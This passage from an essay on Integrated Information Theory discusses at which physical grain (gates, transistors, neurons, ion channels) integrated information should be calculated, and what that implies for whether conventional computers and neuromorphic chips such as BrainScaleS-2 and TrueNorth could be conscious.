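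A link is therefore weak or strong relative to the units it joins. Counting wires gives no upper bound for units that respond to stray voltages, or for the atoms inside a transistor, which have no wires between them. Large complexes may fail to form among these units or atoms for other reasons. Marshall and colleagues expect a large system to need dense connections without "fault lines", places where a cut would make little difference. Noise is another likely obstacle. But these arguments concern silicon in general, and a diagram of gates provides no evidence for them.

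### Two conclusions about the computer

Proponents conclude that a computer does not have the experience of the system it simulates, and that whatever experience it does have is trivial. These two conclusions depend on the gate level to different degrees.

Albantakis and colleagues write that a computer could in principle match everything a conscious person does and still have no experience, or none comparable to a person's in amount and character. A computer with a vast but utterly alien experience would fit the second description. *What we are is more than what we do* makes the stronger prediction that the computer would likely break down into parts without "any meaningful causal structure".

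The table shows how each conclusion fares under different results of a complete search across grains:

| Systems with the highest φs | Does the computer have the simulated experience? | Is its own experience trivial? |
|---|---|---|
| Small groups of gates | No | Yes |
| Small groups of finer parts | No | Yes |
| One large system of finer parts | No | Perhaps not |
| Coarse units with the same table as the target | Yes | Only if the target's is |

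The first conclusion holds in three of the four cases. IIT identifies an experience with a causal structure, and *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) describes the computer study as showing that the computer's structure differs fundamentally from its target's. If the chip's highest φs belonged to millions of atoms, their structure would be even less like the four-unit target's, and it would be much the same kind of structure whatever program the chip ran.

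Only the last case would refute the first conclusion, and the wiring of the 117-unit computer makes that case unlikely. All four simulated units depend on the same multiplexer and clock, which coarse units cannot share. Describing the multiplexer in terms of transistors or electrons would probably not change this, because the same circuit would still serve all four units.

The second conclusion, that the computer has next to no experience, depends much more on the gate level. It requires the first or second case to hold throughout the chip, and the gate-level calculation cannot distinguish the second case from the third. If a large part of the silicon were a complex, the computer might have a rich experience unrelated to its program. Proponents would then have to give up the second conclusion, though they could still deny that a simulated mind is conscious.

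### No level has priority in advance

IIT does not rank levels by how fundamental they are, which gives proponents a good reply to critics who sometimes treat the microphysical level as the real machine and the gates as a convenient summary. If a coarse grain has the highest φs, its units are the ones that exist for the system, and Marshall and colleagues say that these units have no internal structure from the system's own perspective. Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi similarly argue that if the coarse description has more causal power, the coarse causes replace the fine ones, because counting both would count the same causation twice. On either view, the fact that gates consist of atoms is no objection to a gate-level analysis.

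But someone who favours transistors, registers or whole processors can give the same reply. It removes a presumption against gates but gives no reason to prefer them. Proponents still have to show that gates have a higher φs than the alternatives.

The success of digital engineering is some evidence that gates are a special level. *Quantifying emergent complexity* (2026) notes that most possible coarse descriptions are poor, such as one that groups a computer's logic gates at random. Engineers can predict a chip's behaviour from its gates but could not predict it from random groups of transistors. This fits the suggestion that gates are extrinsic units, but it does not show that they have the highest φs. Under the revised formula, it is doubtful that predictability even implies high φs.

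The finest level also has one special role in the theory, because the table over micro units determines the table at every coarser grain. Since nobody has that table for a real object, Marshall and colleagues concede that the theory can at most guide the choice of candidates. Gates are reasonable candidates for a chip, but to justify giving them priority, proponents would need to compare at least one real gate or latch with its own parts, using a measured noise level and the current rules for units.

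## Are brains and brain-like chips held to the same standard?

IIT's proponents simplify neurons in the same way as logic gates. *Consciousness* treats a physical system as a set of elements in a state, and its two examples are neurons and logic gates, each either on or off. But a neuron has far more going on inside it than a transistor. Its voltage varies continuously, thousands of ion channels (protein pores that let charged atoms through) open and close in its membrane, and the cell body alone contains roughly 10¹⁴ atoms. Critics who think it is a mistake to treat a gate as a two-state unit without examining its parts need to either say the same about neurons or explain why the simplification is harmless only for neurons.

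The objection is right about what proponents have to prove, but an error would matter more for the chip. People know they are conscious without calculating φs, so if neurons turned out to be the wrong grain, proponents would have misidentified the units behind an experience that certainly exists. Nobody knows independently whether a chip has any experience, so choosing the wrong grain could lead proponents to the wrong conclusion about whether it is conscious, and nothing would reveal the error.

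### Is a neuron a unit?

Proponents reply that they have not settled on the neuron as the brain's basic unit. In *Intrinsic units*, Marshall and colleagues ask whether the brain's units are synapses, neurons, groups of neurons or something finer, and whether the state that matters lasts a millisecond, a tenth of a second or a second. They regard these as partly experimental questions. IIT requires a macro unit to be more irreducible than anything inside it. Albantakis and colleagues expect real neurons to meet this requirement and "virtual" neurons in a computer program to fail it.

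This optimism has some physical basis. The voltage across a neuron's membrane affects whether its ion channels open, and the current through open channels changes the voltage. An idealised gate has no such feedback loop. But a latch also has a feedback loop, and it still failed in the simple model described earlier because a smaller loop inside it had a higher φs.

A neuron could fail for a similar reason. Consider an idealised ion channel that is either open or closed and switches at random, once a millisecond on average. After t milliseconds, the probability that it is in the state it started in is

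p = ½ (1 + e^(−2t)).

For a time step of 0.36 milliseconds, p is 0.744. Under the revised formula, a single unit's φs peaks at this value of p, reaching 0.427. (Under the original formula, φs approaches 1 as the step gets shorter.) If the channel is an eligible unit, a neuron that includes it as a constituent must have a φs above 0.427. Choosing a longer time step for the neuron doesn't lower this threshold, because the rule also compares the neuron with its parts at shorter time steps.

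Two channels together fall far short, with a φs below 0.01. A typical channel passes about a picoampere, which changes the voltage by a tenth of a millivolt across a membrane resistance of 100 megohms. That shifts another channel's odds of being open by a few per cent at most. Adding more channels leads to the same problem as in a large noisy lattice, because the chance that 20 independent channels all reach the specified state is 0.744²⁰, or about 0.003.

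This doesn't prove that neurons are not units. Channels packed closely together may influence each other more strongly, and a channel is a large protein that would have to pass the test against its own atoms. But nobody has checked. The claim about neurons that Albantakis and colleagues call likely is a conjecture, and it needs the same kind of calculation as a conjecture about gates.

Neurons, unlike gates, are unreliable, and the cap in the revised formula penalises units that almost never err. Proponents therefore have a reason to expect higher values in a brain than in a set of gates. But a neuron's channels and synapses are also unreliable, so unreliability is no reason to choose the whole neuron as the unit over them.

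### Evidence about the grain of experience

For brains, proponents have a prediction that experiments could contradict. According to *Consciousness*, integrated information should peak at neurons or local groups of neurons and not at parts of neurons or whole brain areas. It should also peak at around a tenth of a second and not at a millisecond or ten seconds. The states that matter should be the ones that make a difference to experience, and Tononi and Koch suggest bursting, a high average firing rate and a low one. (That is three states, one more than IIT now allows a unit.)

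The prediction about time is loose, because a peak anywhere from tens of milliseconds to about 100 milliseconds could count as a success. Tononi and Koch say a moment of experience lasts about 100 milliseconds, whereas Leung and Tsuchiya (2022), in *Emergence of Integrated Information at Macro Timescales in Real Neural Recordings*, cite findings that people can tell apart events separated by tens of milliseconds.

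Leung and Tsuchiya describe their study as the first direct use of IIT to look for the time scale of consciousness in neural data. They used recordings from 15 sites in the brains of 13 fruit flies, awake and under anaesthesia. They analysed two sites at a time, counting each as 1 when its voltage was above its median and 0 otherwise. They estimated a TPM from how often each joint state of the two sites followed another. To lengthen the time step, they either skipped ahead a number of milliseconds or averaged the voltage over that interval before assigning the states.

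They first tried both methods, skipping ahead and averaging, on simulated signals that influenced each other after a delay of ten steps, and Φ peaked at ten steps with each method. In the flies, Φ had no such peak. As the step grew longer, Φ tended to fall with skipping and rise with averaging, whether the flies were awake or anaesthetised. A peak appeared, at about 5 milliseconds, only when they used skipping and divided the waking values by those under anaesthesia.

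Five milliseconds is close to the time a signal takes to travel between neurons. It is shorter than the 18 milliseconds each flicker lasts at the fastest rate the fly's eye can follow, which researchers measured from the eye's electrical response rather than the fly's behaviour. In the simulation, Φ peaked at the delay between the two signals, so a peak in a brain might likewise reflect how fast neurons communicate rather than how long a moment of experience lasts. The study also used an older version of IIT and a TPM built from observation rather than intervention.

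The study could not test the spatial half of the prediction, since each electrode picked up the combined activity of many cells. It therefore gives weak evidence about time and none about whether neurons have a higher φs than their parts. *Making Sense of Consciousness as Integrated Information* (2018) raises the further difficulty that a large part of the cortex and thalamus might have the same integrated information as a few neurons in the visual cortex, in which case the theory would need another way to choose between them. Exact ties are improbable in something as irregular as a brain, but if two systems were nearly tied, no realistic measurement could tell which had more integrated information.

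### Why a chip's reports would not help

Better experiments on people could support the general rule that experience has the grain at which φs peaks. But someone would still have to calculate or measure a chip's own causal structure to find where φs peaks in it.

Asking the chip wouldn't settle it either. Suppose a machine says that its experience changes ten times a second. Its program and circuits would produce that sentence whether φs peaked at the transistors, the gates or nowhere in particular. Tononi and Koch themselves hold that no behavioural test is sufficient to establish consciousness. The same problem affects a proposal to study artificial consciousness by analogy with the neural correlates of consciousness, the minimal brain mechanisms that accompany an experience. *Neuromorphic Correlates of Artificial Consciousness* (Ulhaq, 2024) makes this proposal. Researchers usually identify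 the neural correlates by comparing brain activity with what people report, assuming the reports are sincere and accurate, but they can't start from that assumption with a chip.

Tononi and Koch suggest a test in which an engineer connects a small brain-like circuit to a person's brain and the person says whether anything changed. IIT predicts a change only if the circuit becomes part of the person's main complex, which is possible in principle because a complex can combine units of different grains. But a change in what the person says might only reflect the new signals reaching the rest of the brain. The person's reports would be the same with any two implants that sent identical signals, even if the units inside them differed.

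### Two neuromorphic chips

Neuromorphic chips contain many simple electronic neurons that work in parallel and exchange brief pulses called spikes. Cerullo's *The Problem with Phi* (2015) reports that Tononi and Koch expect an electronic device to be conscious if its connections and dynamics are like a brain's, but do not expect this of an ordinary computer running an equivalent emulation.

Chandaria and colleagues explain why the hardware might matter. A language model contains components called attention heads, whose calculations can depend heavily on one another. But on a conventional processor, a control circuit activates the transistors on a fixed schedule and moves data between memory and processor, so the transistors that compute different heads do not constrain each other. Neuromorphic designs keep memory and processing together and can avoid the bottleneck of moving data between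 them.

But an electronic neuron can contain many transistors, each with only a few connections. If transistors were the units, Tononi and Koch's argument that sparse connections lead to small complexes would also apply to the brain-like chip. For the chip to have a causal structure like a brain's, the neuron circuit has to be the unit. Proponents therefore need to justify using this coarser unit for the brain-like chip, just as they need to justify using the gate for an ordinary chip.

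BrainScaleS-2, a chip from Heidelberg University, has 512 neuron circuits that combine analog and digital parts. Each one stores its membrane voltage V as charge on a capacitor and follows a standard model of a neuron:

C dV/dt = −g(V − E) + gΔ e^((V − T)/Δ) − w + I

τ dw/dt = a(V − E) − w

The input current is I, and the exponential term makes the voltage V rise sharply once it passes a threshold near T. The circuit then emits a spike and resets V. The other variable, w, is a slower current that builds up with activity and lowers the voltage again. C, g, E, Δ, τ and a are settings of the circuit.

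V and w influence each other, so the circuit contains the kind of loop that an idealised gate lacks. If a user sets the parameter a to zero and turns off the increase in w after each spike, V no longer affects w and this loop disappears, although the loop that resets the voltage remains. Whether the neuron circuit is a unit could therefore depend on its settings. Its capacitor is also a competing candidate for the unit, much as the NAND gate's conductors were.

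IBM's 2014 TrueNorth chip is fully digital. It simulates about a million neurons with 5.4 billion transistors in 4,096 cores. Each core has a single computing circuit that updates all 256 of the core's neurons, one at a time, every millisecond. Between updates, each neuron's state is a number in memory.

In an idealised core at short time steps, the stored bits of a waiting neuron keep their values and receive nothing from the rest of the core, so under IIT's rules any larger set that includes one of them has a φs of zero. The bits don't affect one another either, so they cannot combine into a unit. Over a full millisecond every neuron gets its turn, but the shared circuit mediates the effects of all 256, and the rule against counting causal power twice lets the analyst assign each part of that circuit to only one neuron.

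| | BrainScaleS-2 | TrueNorth |
|---|---|---|
| State of a neuron | Charge on a capacitor | A number in memory |
| Circuit that updates it | Its own | Shared by 256 neurons |
| Timing of updates | Continuous | Once per millisecond |
| Route for spikes | Shared digital circuits | Shared digital circuits |
| Could one neuron be a unit? | Possibly | No, in the idealised model |

TrueNorth's neurons are thus "virtual" in much the same way as neurons in an ordinary program, even though the chip is neuromorphic. Its cores work in parallel, however, so it has no single bottleneck like the one in the 117-unit computer. A whole core might conceivably be a unit, but a unit with only two states could represent very little of what the core's 256 neurons are doing.

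Shared routing is also a problem for BrainScaleS-2. In a brain, each neuron has its own axon. The chip converts spikes into digital addresses and sends the addresses from many neurons through the same circuits. If the neuron circuits are the units and the routing is background, the analyst can again assign each part of the routing to no more than one neuron. The chip could then fail to form a large complex at the neuron level even if every neuron circuit qualified as a unit.

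BrainScaleS-2 also runs about 1,000 times faster than biological neurons. If φs peaked on the chip at the equivalent of the brain's tenth of a second, a moment of experience there would last a tenth of a millisecond.

### Replacing neurons one at a time

Whether a neuron has its own circuit or shares one also matters in an argument against IIT. Shanahan (2015), in *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, adapts a thought experiment by David Chalmers in which tiny robots gradually replace a person's neurons without changing the person's behaviour. Shanahan takes Tononi and Koch to be committed to the view that consciousness would fade as the neurons are replaced, leaving someone who sincerely but wrongly insists on being conscious.

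When each neuron gets its own robots, IIT does not clearly imply this. If a group of robots qualifies as a unit and responds to every intervention as the neuron did, the neuron-level table and φs stay the same. The experience could then continue, as long as the robots' parts do not form a system with a higher φs. If the group does not qualify, there is no longer a unit where the neuron was. Matching the neuron's outputs does not determine whether the group qualifies.

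Shanahan recognises that the argument has to remove the physical feedback between neurons, so he adds a second version in which the robots only relay signals to an external computer. The computer simulates the neurons and, as more of them move into software, the connections between them too. These simulated neurons are like TrueNorth's, and IIT gives a much stronger reason for denying that they are units. The second version is therefore the better test of whether someone can accept IIT's consequences, but it has little bearing on electronic neurons with their own circuits.

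In Cerullo's version, the signals also travel by radio, to a digital computer running a feed-forward program, and Cerullo concludes that the combined system has a Φ of zero. That would follow if no signals returned to the computer. But if the computer works out each neuron's response separately, its output goes to the robots, which signal to one another, and their signals return to the computer. The whole system then contains a loop, even though the program does not. Its φs might still be low because all the neurons share one computer, but the feed-forward program alone doesn't establish this, because it depends on the hardware and the choice of units.

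Cerullo also finds it highly implausible that replacing one neuron could end all experience at once, but proponents may have to accept something close to that. Tononi and Koch predict that if the connections between the two halves of the brain weakened gradually, one mind would suddenly become two. Replacing neurons could similarly cause a sudden switch from one complex to another, at a point that would depend on the φs of the robots' internal parts.

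### Devices or diagrams?

In their 2025 research proposal, Marshall and colleagues plan to test whether neuromorphic machines could be conscious. They would design a model of a neuromorphic computer, program it to imitate a simple target system, find the computer's complexes, and compare its causal structure with the target's. They list three possible outcomes: the machine has almost no causal structure of its own, a rich one unrelated to the target's, or a rich one that matches the target's. They leave quantum computers for later work.

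Marshall and colleagues' plan leans towards assessing a neuromorphic system's diagram rather than the physical device. They say they can derive such systems' tables "directly from their implementation", which might suggest a physical device. But their general method for artificial systems uses the architecture and its update rules, as it did for the 117-unit computer. They mention BrainScaleS as a practical way to run the simulations and do not propose to measure its circuits. Their search at coarser grains may well group the model's elements into larger units, but they describe no comparison between an electronic neuron and the transistors and capacitors that make it up.

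A model whose basic elements are whole neurons rules out that comparison from the start. A high Φ would then show that the neuromorphic diagram describes an integrated system, but it would support a positive verdict on a chip only as much as a low Φ for a gate diagram supports a negative one. BrainScaleS-2 would be a good system for making the comparison, because its users can read the voltage inside a neuron circuit while it runs, change the circuit's settings and see how it responds.
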